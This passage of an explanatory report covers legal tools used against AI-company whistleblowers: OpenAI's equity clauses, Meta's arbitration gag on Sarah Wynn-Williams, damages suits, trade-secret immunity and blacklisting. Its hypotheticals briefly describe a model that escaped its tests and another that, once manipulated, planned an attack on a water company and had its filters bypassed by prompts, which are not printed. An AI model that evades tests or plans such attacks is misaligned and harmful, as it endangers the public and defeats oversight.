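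OpenAI's powers over equity went beyond the exit agreement. The founding documents of the holding company that managed the units, which chief executive Sam Altman signed in April 2023, let OpenAI reduce the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion". This was the most dangerous clause for a whistleblower, because it did not depend on her refusing to sign the exit agreement. If OpenAI fired her, she could lose her vested units as well as her unvested ones.

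The same documents gave OpenAI full discretion over who could join a tender offer, which it used as a second threat. After one former employee declined to sign and found a lawyer, OpenAI sent him new papers that no longer mentioned cancellation but said that people who did not sign would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". Vox notes that this could make the equity nearly worthless to him while letting OpenAI truthfully say it had never taken any back. Even people who signed could sell only if they complied with all company policies "as determined by OpenAI", according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024).

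CNBC also found a clause that let OpenAI buy back a former employee's units at any time for their "fair market value". This alarmed staff because, when they received their units, they had to report a fair market value of $0 to the tax authority. The buy-back value could be different, since a claim on future profits can have no value for tax purposes when it is granted and be worth a great deal five years later. A court would probably look at the value on the day of the buy-back, and the price in the last tender offer would be strong evidence of it. Still, former employees who asked OpenAI whether they could lose their units for nothing had good reason to want a written answer. OpenAI told CNBC that it had never cancelled vested equity or required a repurchase at $0.

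Lawyers disagreed about how unusual OpenAI's equity terms were, partly because they were discussing different clauses. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI was taking a tough line on staff reselling private shares but was far from the only company to do so. Excluding people from tender offers is harder to challenge than cancelling their vested equity, because private companies do not normally promise staff a tender offer.

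Some of OpenAI's limits on former employees also had ordinary business reasons. In at least two tender offers, former employees could sell up to $2 million each, while current staff could sell up to $10 million and usually sold months earlier. OpenAI said it dealt with current staff first to avoid delaying them and to find out how much they wanted to sell. People who had joined competitors had to sell outside the official offer, because the law requires a company to give every seller in a tender offer certain information, and OpenAI did not want rivals to see it. That is a fair reason to treat them differently, but OpenAI had so many categories of seller and so much discretion that a critic it excluded would struggle to show that criticism was the reason.

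### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to build AI responsibly. In a public statement that thezvi reproduces, Kokotajlo says it was clear from the paperwork and his exchanges with OpenAI that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he refused to sign the paperwork. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more than the equity. He told OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical, and the company accepted his decision.

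Kokotajlo's equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million, so losing it would have left the family with roughly $300,000 to $350,000. That is enough to live on while looking for work, and Kokotajlo said they were doing fine. A colleague with large debts could hardly have made the same choice.

Even at that price, he was not free to say everything he knew. AIWI points out that he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining. By refusing to sign, he kept only the right to criticise OpenAI using opinion and public facts.

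Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end. He mentioned what refusing to sign would cost him in a comment on the forum LessWrong on 11 May, and Vox published its first article on 17 May. OpenAI contacted him within three hours, and then told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. Because he had resigned in April, his 60 days to sign could not have run out before the end of May, so OpenAI may never have reached the point of cancelling anything. Its statement that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity may therefore be true. But nearly everyone before Kokotajlo seems to have signed, so OpenAI would have had almost no need to carry out its threat.

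It is hard to know what the public missed as a result. Most people who signed probably had no warning to give and lost little by promising silence, but the few who had one could not even say that they had made the promise.

### Whether shares count as wages

In California, an employer must pay a dismissed employee's earned wages immediately, and under section 206.5 of the Labor Code it cannot make her sign a release to get them. If vested units are wages, OpenAI's demand was almost certainly unlawful. OpenAI could have replied that the units were a *conditional grant*, a benefit that belongs to the employee only if she meets certain conditions, and that signing a release was one of them.

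The leading case on vesting conditions is *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009). David Schachter, a stockbroker, took part of his pay in discounted shares that would vest if he stayed for two years. He resigned early and lost both the shares and the pay that had gone into them. The California Supreme Court ruled that Citigroup owed him nothing because he had agreed to the condition and, by leaving early, had not earned the shares.

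Companies can usually keep the unvested shares of someone who resigns. The law is less clear when the company fires someone, because the company has then stopped the employee from meeting the vesting condition. Under Citigroup's plan, employees dismissed without cause lost their unvested shares but got back the pay they had put into them. In *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000), the California Supreme Court remarked that an employer might break its duty of good faith by firing someone to cheat them out of a benefit to which they were clearly entitled, such as pay they had already earned. This would help an employee fired so that the company could cancel her vested units, but it would help less if she were fired the day before a vesting cliff, when she is not yet entitled to any.

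The reasoning in *Schachter* favours someone with vested units, because she has done the work that the grant required. She could also argue that a "general release" does not normally include a promise of lifelong silence, so OpenAI was trying to add a new condition after she had earned the units. A new term usually requires something in return, and OpenAI offered only what she already had. These arguments are strong, but no court had ruled on them when OpenAI withdrew its terms.

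Other decisions favor employers. In *IBM v. Bajorek* (1999), a federal appeals court held that stock options were not wages under California law, and let IBM seek the option profits of a former employee who had joined a competitor. In *LKQ v. Rutledge* (2024), the Supreme Court of Delaware, where many US companies are incorporated, took a favorable view of agreements under which departing employees forfeit shares if they join a competitor. A company might try a similar clause against people who criticize it. Employees in California can often avoid Delaware law, because section 925 of the California Labor Code lets them reject a term that imposes another state's law as a condition of the job, unless their own lawyer helped negotiate it.

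### What a court can give back

An employee who wins a case over cancelled shares may get the shares themselves, their value in money, or a *declaration* that the clause is void. She can ask for a declaration before the company carries out its threat, and a letter threatening to cancel her units might well be enough to bring the case. However, she would have to start a public dispute with the company to find out whether she can do so without losing her equity.

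Whether a court returns an employee's equity or awards her money can matter a great deal. Investors valued OpenAI at about $80 billion in May 2024 and $500 billion in October 2025. If the price of a unit had risen in proportion, Kokotajlo's $2 million in units would have been worth $12.5 million, or somewhat less because new shares dilute old ones. An order to return the units would have given him that full amount, while an award of their value on the day of cancellation, plus interest, would have given him perhaps a sixth of it.

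Exclusion from a tender offer is harder to put right, since the employee still owns her shares. Someone whom OpenAI excluded from a sale in early 2024 and who sold in October 2025 instead would have made far more money as a result, so a judge would struggle to find a financial loss. Some employees also don't want to sell. Anthropic's April 2026 tender offer reportedly attracted fewer sellers than buyers wanted because staff preferred to keep their shares (Augment, *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender*). But exclusion hurts people who need the money now, for a house or a lawyer, or who fear that the price will fall. It also keeps them dependent on the company's goodwill until the next sale.

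To recover unvested shares, the employee has to win her case about the firing. The court may then include in her award the shares that would have vested if she had stayed. The engineer's back pay over two years came to $240,000, but she would also have received shares worth $1.2 million at the original price, vesting at $50,000 a month. The company would argue that the court should deduct the shares she got from her new employer, and that she might have left anyway. Even so, equity makes an unlawful firing much more expensive for the company than back pay alone would.

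### OpenAI's terms since 2024

OpenAI rewrote its rules on share sales in June 2024. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) describes a document in which the company gave current and former staff the same sales limit and let people working at competitors take part in its official tender offers. OpenAI also said it would not enforce the clause on forced buy-backs at fair market value, and would revise its equity documents to match. Fortune (2024) reported that the company loosened the rules for its next tender offer. In the October 2025 sale, each person could sell up to $30 million of shares, according to Allocations, a firm that sets up investment vehicles. More than 600 people, including former employees, sold about $6.6 billion of shares in total.

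Former staff still come second when people want to sell more shares than investors have agreed to buy. Suppose investors will buy $6 billion of shares, current staff offer $5 billion and former staff offer $3 billion. If current staff sell all of theirs, former staff can sell only a third of theirs. This applies to everyone who leaves, so it is a poor way to punish one critic, but it gives people a reason to stay until they have sold. OpenAI had also let current employees donate vested equity to charity, which brings tax benefits, and the new document did not settle whether former employees could do the same.

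It is unclear whether OpenAI dropped its requirement that sellers comply with all company policies. If it did not, it could still find a reason to exclude someone from selling. The 2024 letter on a right to warn asked companies not to retaliate by "hindering any vested economic benefit", which covers exclusion and lower sales limits as well as cancellation. OpenAI's new rules meet most of that request. But they do not bind other companies, and Bullock and Arnold note that the law that allowed OpenAI to propose its old terms did not change.

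None of these promises covers unvested equity. Under the current terms, the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 should keep their vested shares but would normally lose their unvested shares.

### After a public listing

SpaceX, which owns xAI, and Anthropic both listed their shares on the stock market in 2026. Listing removes most of a private company's power over share sales, because shareholders can sell to strangers through a broker and the company does not choose who can sell. Shares also become harder to cancel. Once they are in the employee's own brokerage account, the company generally has to go to court to get them back, whereas before it might only have had to change its own records. And because the market sets a price every day, nobody can plausibly claim that the shares are worth $0.

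Even after a company lists its shares, staff may have to wait to sell theirs because of a *lock-up*, an agreement not to sell for a set period, often 180 days. This keeps insiders from pushing the price down by selling many shares at once. A 180-day lock-up starting at Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 would end in mid-May 2027, though companies often release some shares sooner. Lock-ups usually cover all staff alike, so a company can't easily use one to punish a single critic unless it can arrange early release for the people it favours.

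Former employees can be unable to sell their vested shares even when a company is preparing to list. Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, has about $700,000 in vested shares. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, reports that he cannot sell them until OpenAI has listed and the lock-up has ended. OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing the month before. Nothing suggests that it singled Ho out, and he was still able to say publicly that AI companies were overvalued and that his former colleagues should sell while they could. But the shares make up a large part of his wealth, and he cannot control when he can sell them.

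Like anyone who owns shares in a company and warns that it is dangerous, Ho risked lowering the value of his own investment. Coxon avoided this conflict of interest at Anthropic by leaving before any of his equity vested. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation there, although he still owns shares in OpenAI, where he worked before. Once a company is publicly listed, a worried employee can remove the conflict at less cost by selling her vested shares before she speaks.

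Selling listed shares before speaking out is risky for anyone who plans to reveal a secret, because the law forbids trading on important information that the public does not have. A researcher who knows that a model has escaped its tests, and expects the share price to fall when this comes out, may not be allowed to sell first. If she does, she may face an insider-trading investigation, which would give the company an easy way to discredit her. If she waits until the news is public, she sells at the lower price. A listing therefore helps people who only want to criticise the company more than it helps people who have something new to disclose.

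A public listing also doesn't protect unvested shares, and it may make the threat of losing them stronger. Employees at a private company may not be able to sell their shares for years after they vest, whereas employees at a listed company can usually sell within weeks of vesting once any lock-up has ended, so they can see how much money they would lose if the company fired them.

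## Lawsuits for damages

When a company fires an employee or cancels her shares, she loses things that came from the company, but a lawsuit can also take her savings, her house and part of her future wages. *Damages*, the money a court orders one side to pay the other for a loss, do not depend on what she earned or can afford. Bankruptcy usually clears such a debt unless a court finds that she injured the company wilfully and maliciously. She therefore cannot work out the worst case in advance, although she can for a dismissal.

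A company can still sue an employee over something she publishes years after resigning. In California it generally has one year to sue for defamation and four for breach of a written contract. Federal trade-secret law allows three years from when the company discovered, or should have discovered, the disclosure. If she has promised never to criticise the company, each new critical remark may be a new breach with its own four-year deadline.

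When a company sues someone for publishing a document, its motive is rarely in doubt, because the claim has to name the document. Motive is much harder to prove in firing cases. The dispute in these lawsuits is over whether the person was free to publish the document. Outsiders can usually read a claim once it reaches a court, but they seldom see a lawyer's letter threatening to sue or a case before a private arbitrator.

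### What the company can sue for

| Claim | What the company must show | What it can recover | Does truth defeat the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Breach of a confidentiality agreement** | A valid agreement, and disclosure of information it covers | Its proven loss, or a sum that the agreement fixed in advance | No |
| **Breach of a non-disparagement agreement** | A valid agreement, and a critical remark | The same | No |
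| **Trade-secret misappropriation** | A trade secret, and its wrongful taking, use or disclosure | Its loss and the employee's gain, or a reasonable licence fee, and up to three times as much if she acted wilfully and maliciously | No |
| **Defamation** | A false statement of fact that harms its reputation, made with sufficient fault | Compensation for the harm, and sometimes punitive damages | Yes |

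Companies often struggle to prove what a broken promise cost them. If customers leave after an embarrassing report, the company has to show that they left because of it. California also does not allow punitive damages for breach of contract. Some agreements avoid the problem of proof by setting a fixed sum for each breach, known as *liquidated damages*. A California court will enforce the sum unless it was unreasonable when the two sides signed. A sum that bears no relation to the likely harm is a penalty, which the court will not enforce.

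Trade-secret claims can produce the largest damages. If a jury put the company's loss at $10 million and found the employee's conduct wilful and malicious, she could owe $30 million. LawAI, a research institute that works on AI and law, points out in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* that prosecutors can also bring criminal charges for disclosing trade secrets.

Defamation is the hardest claim for a company to win. A large AI company would almost certainly count as a public figure, so it would have to prove that the speaker knew her statement was false or seriously doubted it was true. If the speaker signed a non-disparagement agreement, the company can sue her under that agreement without proving any of this, even if her statement was true.

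### Orders before any ruling on the merits

A company that wants silence more than money can ask a court for an *injunction*, an order to do something or stop doing it. A judge can grant a temporary one within days, before any trial, if the company will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest.

This makes good sense for a stolen file that has not yet spread, but US courts are very reluctant to do the same for criticism. An order that stops speech before a court has found it unlawful is a *prior restraint*, and judges presume that it violates the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. In *Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen* (2007), the California Supreme Court allowed an order against repeating particular statements, but only after a court had found them defamatory at trial.

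In *arbitration*, both sides have agreed by contract to let a private decision-maker settle their disputes. Hearings are usually closed, and courts can overturn the result only on narrow grounds. An emergency arbitrator can act as fast as a judge. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private parties, so how far it limits an arbitrator, whose power comes from a contract, is disputed. An employee who signed an arbitration clause may therefore be bound by an order that a judge would have refused to make.

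### Meta against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Sarah Wynn-Williams was director of global public policy at Facebook, now Meta, until the company fired her in 2017. Her memoir, *Careless People*, accuses executives of sexual harassment and describes Mark Zuckerberg's alleged efforts to please Chinese officials. According to Fortune (2026), Meta says the book is full of inaccuracies and breaks the agreement she signed when she left. A spokesman said the company had fired her for "poor performance and toxic behavior".

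Most of the detail about the dispute comes from *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a court filing by her law firm, Selendy Gay. On 6 March 2025 Meta wrote to her publishers and threatened them with a defamation claim. The next day it began an arbitration against her based entirely on the non-disparagement clause, so it no longer had to show that anything in the book was false. PEN America, which defends writers' freedom of expression, noted that the resulting order applied whether or not her allegations were true.

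The emergency arbitrator heard the case on 11 March, the day the book came out, and ruled on 12 March. Wynn-Williams did not attend. Her lawyers say Meta had sent notice only to an old email address from her 2017 contact card, although it knew a working address and used it to deliver the order. The publisher, Macmillan, attended. It argued that the agreement did not bind it, as Insurance Journal's *Meta Wins Halt to Promotion of Tell-All Book by Ex-Employee* (2025) reports. The book stayed on sale and became a bestseller.

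The book was therefore still published, but the order keeps its author from talking about it. It bars her from making "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about Meta and from promoting the book, and requires her to retract earlier criticism. She asked the arbitrator to lift it, but he refused and suggested that she could not even talk informally with legislators in the US and Europe, because they might repeat her allegations. She testified before a US Senate subcommittee nine days later, but lawmakers learn about an industry mostly through informal conversations.

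Meta is seeking $50,000 from the whistleblower for each breach of the non-disparagement clause, plus compensatory damages, punitive damages and the book profits it attributes to the breaches. In a separate application, it is seeking $1,500 for each alleged violation of the arbitrator's order, plus legal fees. Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* reports Meta's response that she agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted a $780,000 payout. At $50,000 each, sixteen breaches would cost her $800,000, which is more than the payout.

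Meta has a point, since a person who takes a large sum for a promise should normally keep it. Wynn-Williams says she signed under duress. Her lawyers also rely on a 2022 federal law that lets people take sexual-harassment disputes to court despite an arbitration clause, and on Meta's 2018 public promise to stop forcing such claims into arbitration. She could also challenge the $50,000. If one casual remark costs as much as an interview that millions watch, the figure looks more like a penalty than an estimate of harm.

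The order's vagueness has made it more powerful. In spring 2026 the arbitrator now in charge of the case warned Wynn-Williams about appearing at events where she should know that the book will be on sale and that her presence will probably help sell it. He would not say how this applied to the Hay Festival, a literary festival in Wales. Her lawyers asked the organisers not to sell the book there, and she sat through her own panel in silence. Meta still asked for further sanctions, according to Selendy Gay, citing press reports that the publicity had increased sales. It also asked for a list of her future public appearances.

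The arbitrator scheduled the full hearing for October 2026, 19 months after the emergency order. On 2 December Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole* described the order as still in force. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* that Wynn-Williams has written of rehearsing sentences before she speaks and often stopping herself.

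She may have had the better legal case. Experts told the Californian broadcaster KQED in 2025 that federal and state labour laws protected the book and its author, and in 2024 the National Labor Relations Board had invalidated a non-disparagement clause in another Meta separation agreement. However, federal labour law generally does not cover managers, which could be a problem for a former director. Even a strong defence would not have let her speak freely while the dispute continued.

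In *Emily Maitlis's diary*, a column about Wynn-Williams, Maitlis (2026) asks what would happen to an employee of Anthropic, Google or Meta who saw a threat to humanity and wanted to warn the public. OpenAI and Anthropic have largely given up non-disparagement clauses, so they would have to rely on confidentiality against a new recruit.

### The cost of a defence

In the US each side normally pays its own lawyers, even if it wins. A dispute can be expensive even if the company never sues, as it was for Tyler Shultz, who worked at the blood-testing company Theranos. In 2014 he told the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, that the company was mishandling its quality checks. He resigned and later became a source for the Wall Street Journal. In 2015 the company's lawyers accused him of revealing trade secrets and pressed him to sign a statement about his contacts with the newspaper, but he refused. Theranos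 never sued him, but the Journal reported in November 2016 that his parents had spent more than $400,000 on his legal fees.

The engineer who reported the skipped security test stood to lose about $150,000 in wages if her company fired her. A legal bill like Shultz's would be well over twice that, and she would owe it even if all the company's accusations were false. A fired employee who sues can often find a lawyer who will work for a share of the award, but a defendant has no award to share, so she has to pay as the case goes along, find a charity to help her, or settle. The company can offer to drop the case if she withdraws what she said and promises to stay quiet, and a sensible person might well accept even with a good defence.

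The threat of a lawsuit doesn't always silence people. Theranos's lawyers also sent a letter to Erika Cheung, a former employee in the company's laboratory. She then wrote to the federal regulator, whose inspectors found serious problems in the laboratory. Holmes later went to prison for defrauding investors. But Cheung and Shultz were unusually determined, and Shultz's parents could pay his legal fees.

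It is hard to know how often AI companies threaten to sue people who disclose risks, because lawyers' letters are private and people who back down after receiving one have good reason not to mention it. The best-known suits by AI companies against former staff concern secrets allegedly taken to a rival, not disclosures about risks.

OpenAI has used legal demands against outside critics, though not in a claim for damages. In 2025, while defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, it subpoenaed several non-profit groups. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, one of the groups, said a sheriff's deputy came to his door at dinner time with a demand for his private messages, including any with former OpenAI employees. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the groups' criticism. A defendant may reasonably ask this, but the demand would still have alarmed a former employee who had talked to Encode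 in confidence.

### The trade-secret immunity

The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law of 2016, gives immunity under federal and state trade-secret law to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official or to a lawyer. The disclosure must be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law" (quoted by LawAI). Because the violation need only be suspected, the person does not have to be right about it. The immunity also covers a secret in a court document filed under seal, and an employee who sues over retaliation may use the secret in her case on similar terms.

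The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists, private safety groups or the public. It also depends on the purpose of the disclosure, so an employee who tells an official about a dangerous model that breaks no law falls outside it, however careful she is. The advocacy site Whistleblower Network News describes the law as letting anyone disclose a trade secret confidentially to a law-enforcement or regulatory agency. Someone who relied on that summary could miss the purpose requirement, which is the condition most likely to exclude her from the immunity in an AI case.

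The immunity is also limited to trade-secret law, so a company can still try suing for breach of contract. Even in a trade-secret case, the immunity may not end the lawsuit quickly. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken boxes of documents and given them to his lawyer. He said he did so to report unlawful practices. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the claim because the employee had not yet established the facts that would give him immunity. The judge also ordered him to return the documents.

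Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with their staff. If an employer fails to tell an employee about it, the employer cannot collect legal fees or the extra damages for wilful and malicious conduct from that employee, but it can still collect ordinary damages.

### California's law against suits aimed at public speech

A *SLAPP* (strategic lawsuit against public participation) is a claim that someone brings mainly to burden a critic with the cost of defending it. California's anti-SLAPP law, section 425.16 of the Code of Civil Procedure, lets the critic ask a judge to strike such a claim at the start. She must first show that the claim arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue, which a warning about AI almost certainly is. The company suing her must then show that it has a realistic chance of winning. If it cannot, the judge strikes the claim and the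 company pays her legal fees. Until the judge rules, the company normally cannot demand documents from her or question her under oath, which keeps her costs down.

This is excellent protection against defamation claims, but it does much less against a company with a signed contract. In *Navellier v. Sletten* (2002), the California Supreme Court explained that someone who has validly promised not to speak cannot use the law to escape the consequences of breaking that promise. The agreement, the publication and some evidence of loss will probably be enough for the company's claim to survive.

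A company can also choose where to bring its case. Federal courts in California do not apply the state's anti-SLAPP law to federal claims, such as those under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. A California appeal court held in *Sheppard v. Lightpost Museum Fund* (2006) that the law does not apply to claims in arbitration. Someone in Wynn-Williams's position therefore can't use it to end the arbitration, even though most people would call her case a SLAPP. Many other states have similar laws, but their strength varies considerably.

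### The public-policy limit on contracts

Courts will not enforce a promise that would seriously harm the public, such as an agreement not to tell the police about a crime. Statutes and regulations add more specific limits. California voids many clauses that would stop employees from discussing harassment or discrimination. An SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. Whistleblower Network News points out that a former employee can report an illegal agreement to the SEC anonymously, through a lawyer, so she doesn't have to challenge the company in court herself.

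Beyond such rules, the limit is hard to predict because the judge weighs the value of the disclosure against the value of keeping promises. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), Mary Cafasso suspected her employer of cheating the government and copied almost 11 gigabytes of its files before leaving. The company won its claim for breach of her confidentiality agreement. A federal appeals court saw some merit in a public-policy exception for whistleblowers, but held that it could not excuse taking so much material so indiscriminately. A researcher who suspects her employer and has only an hour to collect evidence may easily make the same mistake.

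LawAI observes that a company may write an over-broad agreement just to be safe, without meaning to silence anyone. The effect on staff is much the same as if the company had meant to, because an employee cannot tell which parts a court would refuse to enforce, and her lawyer may not know either. European Union law gives qualifying whistleblowers broader immunity from liability.

### If the engineer publishes a risk assessment

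Suppose the engineer, now dismissed, publishes a 30-page internal risk assessment of her old company's newest model. The first 28 pages describe tests in which the model, after some manipulation, planned a damaging attack on a water company, and record that managers released the model with filters the testers thought weak. The last two pages give the exact prompts that got past the filters. The company has broken no law and told no lies about the tests. She also publishes a post calling the managers reckless.

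She will probably lose on the confidentiality agreement. She signed it, and the assessment was plainly confidential. She can argue that public policy forbids hiding a danger like this, but the judge will notice that no law was broken, that she went public instead of going to a regulator, and that the public didn't need the last two pages. If a customer cancelled a contract because of the assessment, she could owe the profit the company would have made on it, for example $5 million.

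An employee who calls her managers reckless in a post breaks no promise unless she signed a non-disparagement agreement. If the agreement set damages at $50,000 per breach, as Meta's allegedly does, the post and ten interviews repeating it would come to $550,000. She could challenge the amount as a penalty, and the agreement itself if she signed it under pressure.

The trade-secret claim depends on which pages the company relies on. The prompts may well be trade secrets, as may any unpublished training methods in the assessment. The finding that the model is dangerous is less likely to qualify. Keeping it secret may be worth a lot to the company, but mainly because it would otherwise lose customers, and a rival could do little with the information. The federal immunity does not protect her, since she told the public and suspected no violation. If a jury put the loss from the prompts at $2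 million, she might owe up to $6 million. To get the higher sum, the company would have to prove malice, and she would reply that she meant to warn people.

A defamation claim would fail, because the assessment is genuine and "reckless" is an opinion based on facts she has set out. In a California court, she could probably have the claim struck out and recover her legal costs for that part of the case. A well-advised company would therefore leave out the defamation claim, which is the one she can best defend against.

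Her position would have been better if she had published only a summary of the findings, and better still if she had told an official in confidence. But even then the trade-secret immunity would not have covered her, because she had no violation to report. She would have needed another law that protects reports of danger, or for the company to choose not to sue.

### Why companies want to keep the right to sue

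An AI company's most valuable property is the *weights* of its models, the numbers they acquired in training. Weights can fit on a few hard drives, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. LawAI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's weights and methods just by hiring someone who had access to them, and developers would have less reason to invest in research. Disclosures could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce a dangerous capability, so the public also has an interest in keeping some of these secrets.

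In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, who had worked there as an engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about Grok around the time he sold about $7 million of his shares and accepted a job at OpenAI. Within days a federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. xAI did not accuse him of warning anyone about a danger. If its allegations are true, the suit was an ordinary use of trade-secret law and should not count as retaliation.

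Espionage is also a real threat. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets and of economic espionage to benefit China. Prosecutors, not Google, brought that case, and the threat of prison probably deters spies more than a civil suit. But a prosecution takes time to prepare, while a company can ask a judge for an order the day it discovers the theft.

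A company might add that a thief could claim to be a whistleblower, for instance by sending a safety memo to a journalist along with the stolen files. Courts can resolve most such cases by looking at what the person took and who received it. People don't need a copy of the weights to learn that a model failed a test, and a whistleblower would have little reason to report the failure to a competitor.

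These arguments are strong for injunctions but weaker for damages. If the aim is to keep attack instructions away from attackers, an immediate order to take them down does more good than a $5 million judgment three years later that most employees could never pay. The threat of damages does stop some people from publishing in the first place, when an injunction would come too late, but it also deters people who have only a danger to report. The engineer's assessment contains both attack instructions and a warning of danger, and a judge could order her to remove the last two pages without making her pay for the other 28.

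## Blacklisting

An employee who loses her job or a lawsuit can earn back some of the money by working somewhere else, unless her old employer blacklists her. Blacklisting means acting, alone or with others, to keep a former employee from getting other work.

Suppose the engineer who was fired after reporting a skipped security test applies to a rival AI company, which rejects her. Several events could explain the rejection.

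| What happened | Who acted? | Is it blacklisting? |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest bad reference:** the rival asked about her, and her old director truthfully said that she missed deadlines | The former employer | No, if he would say the same about anyone with her record |
| **False reference:** the director said she had copied model files, knowing that she hadn't | The former employer | Yes, if he lied because of her report |
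| **Private word:** because of her report, the director advised one of the rival's investors, unasked, to keep her out | The former employer | Yes, even if he said nothing false |
| **Agreement between employers:** the two companies agreed not to hire people who make such reports | Both companies | Yes |
| **The rival's own decision:** a recruiter had read about her and feared that she would report the rival next | Only the rival | No |

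A rule that binds former employers cannot stop a rival company from deciding on its own not to hire someone. California forbids employers to retaliate against an employee for a protected report she made in an earlier job, but that may not help someone the employer never hired.

A true reference about the warning is harder to classify. If the rival asks why she left, the director may answer that she complained about security testing and the company let her go soon afterwards. This may keep her from getting the job even though it is accurate. It makes sense to count it as blacklisting if he mentions the complaint to discourage the rival from hiring her, because he could not have used it against her if she had kept quiet. But a rival has a fair interest in knowing that a candidate published working attack instructions. As with firing, the answer depends on whether she should have been free to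 make the disclosure.

### A loss that is hard to see

Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so a few phone calls could end a specialist's career in that field. The engineer earned $300,000 a year in salary and $600,000 in shares. If no AI company will hire her and she takes a university post at $150,000, she loses $750,000 a year, or $7.5 million over ten years. Unlike a lawsuit, blacklisting cannot take her savings, but she cannot work out the worst case in advance because she does not know how many employers will hear about her or how long they will remember.

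Resigning first does not protect an employee from blacklisting. Even years after she leaves, a former manager can call a prospective employer and advise against hiring her.

Blacklisting is the hardest form of retaliation to detect. An employee knows when she has been fired, but a blacklisted one may get only the same polite rejection as hundreds of other applicants. In 2009 Britain's data-protection regulator raided the Consulting Association, a small office that kept secret files on 3,213 workers and checked job applicants' names for more than 40 construction firms. Some files recorded that a worker had complained about safety on site. Many of the workers on file had spent years wondering why nobody would hire them.

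A court can award a blacklisted employee lost wages and order the company to stop making a false statement about her. But it can do little about the effect on companies that have already heard the statement, and it normally cannot order a rival that did nothing wrong to hire her.

### False references in California

Section 1050 of California's Labor Code makes it a crime for an employer to use "any misrepresentation" to prevent, or try to prevent, a former employee from getting a job, whether she resigned or was dismissed. Section 1052, reproduced in Justia's *Labor Code Section 1050-1057* (2010), makes a company liable if it knowingly lets a manager do this or fails to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

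Section 1053 allows an employer to state truthfully why someone left if another person asks. Giving the reason unasked, or including a hidden signal in the reference, such as a mark that means something different from the words, is *prima facie evidence* of a violation. This is enough to prove the violation unless the employer rebuts it, presumably by showing that its statement was true.

Section 1054 lets the former employee sue for *treble damages*, three times her actual loss, even if no prosecutor has brought a case. She generally has to prove that her old employer lied to a prospective one to stop her from getting the job, and that the lie harmed her. Suppose the director's lie about copied files makes the rival withdraw an offer of $300,000 a year, and the engineer needs a year to find a similar job. Her $300,000 in lost wages would be tripled to $900,000, nearly four times her back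 pay for the dismissal. The law firm Seyfarth notes in *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) that she may not be able to collect punitive damages on top of this.

Companies cannot easily make staff sign these rights away. The California Department of Industrial Relations (1994) gave an opinion on a form in which an employee released everyone from liability for what they disclosed about her. It warned that the wording might be misleading, because Californians cannot waive a law that exists for a public purpose. The state's Labor Commissioner can also enforce claims under section 1050.

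The penalties are strong, but the law has several gaps. It does not cover a lie that keeps someone from being rehired by the same company, according to a law firm's guide, *Labor Code § 1050. Misrepresentation preventing former employee from obtaining employment*. A California appeals court held that it also does not apply once the employee has started her new job, according to The HR Specialist's *No interference with obtaining employment if ex-employee already has job* (2019). If her former director calls the rival company with the same lie in her second week there, the employee has to rely on other law, such as defamation.

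Warning an investor against a former employee may also fall outside the law, because someone raising money for a start-up is not seeking employment. She could sue for interference with her business prospects, but California courts would require her to show that the company did something wrongful in itself, such as lying or making threats. AI companies have influence over investors. Reuters reported in October 2024 that OpenAI had asked investors not to back five rivals, including one founded by its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI told investors only that they would lose access to its confidential information if they took an active stake in a competitor. The reported motive was commercial in either case, but a company could use the same influence against a critic.

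Section 1050's most serious gap is that it covers only misrepresentation. A director who wants to harm a whistleblower may not need to lie, because the fact that she reported her last employer can be enough to deter the next one from hiring her.

Many large companies confirm only a former employee's job title and dates because they fear lawsuits, and even a favorable reference can lead to one. Seyfarth describes a California school district that praised a former employee's work with children without mentioning his misconduct with them. He molested a child in his next job, and the child was able to sue the district. Confirming only title and dates protects a whistleblower from a hostile official reference, but it does not stop a manager from texting a friend at another company. AI researchers often have former colleagues at several rivals, so an informal message may well matter more than the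 official reference.

### Agreements not to hire

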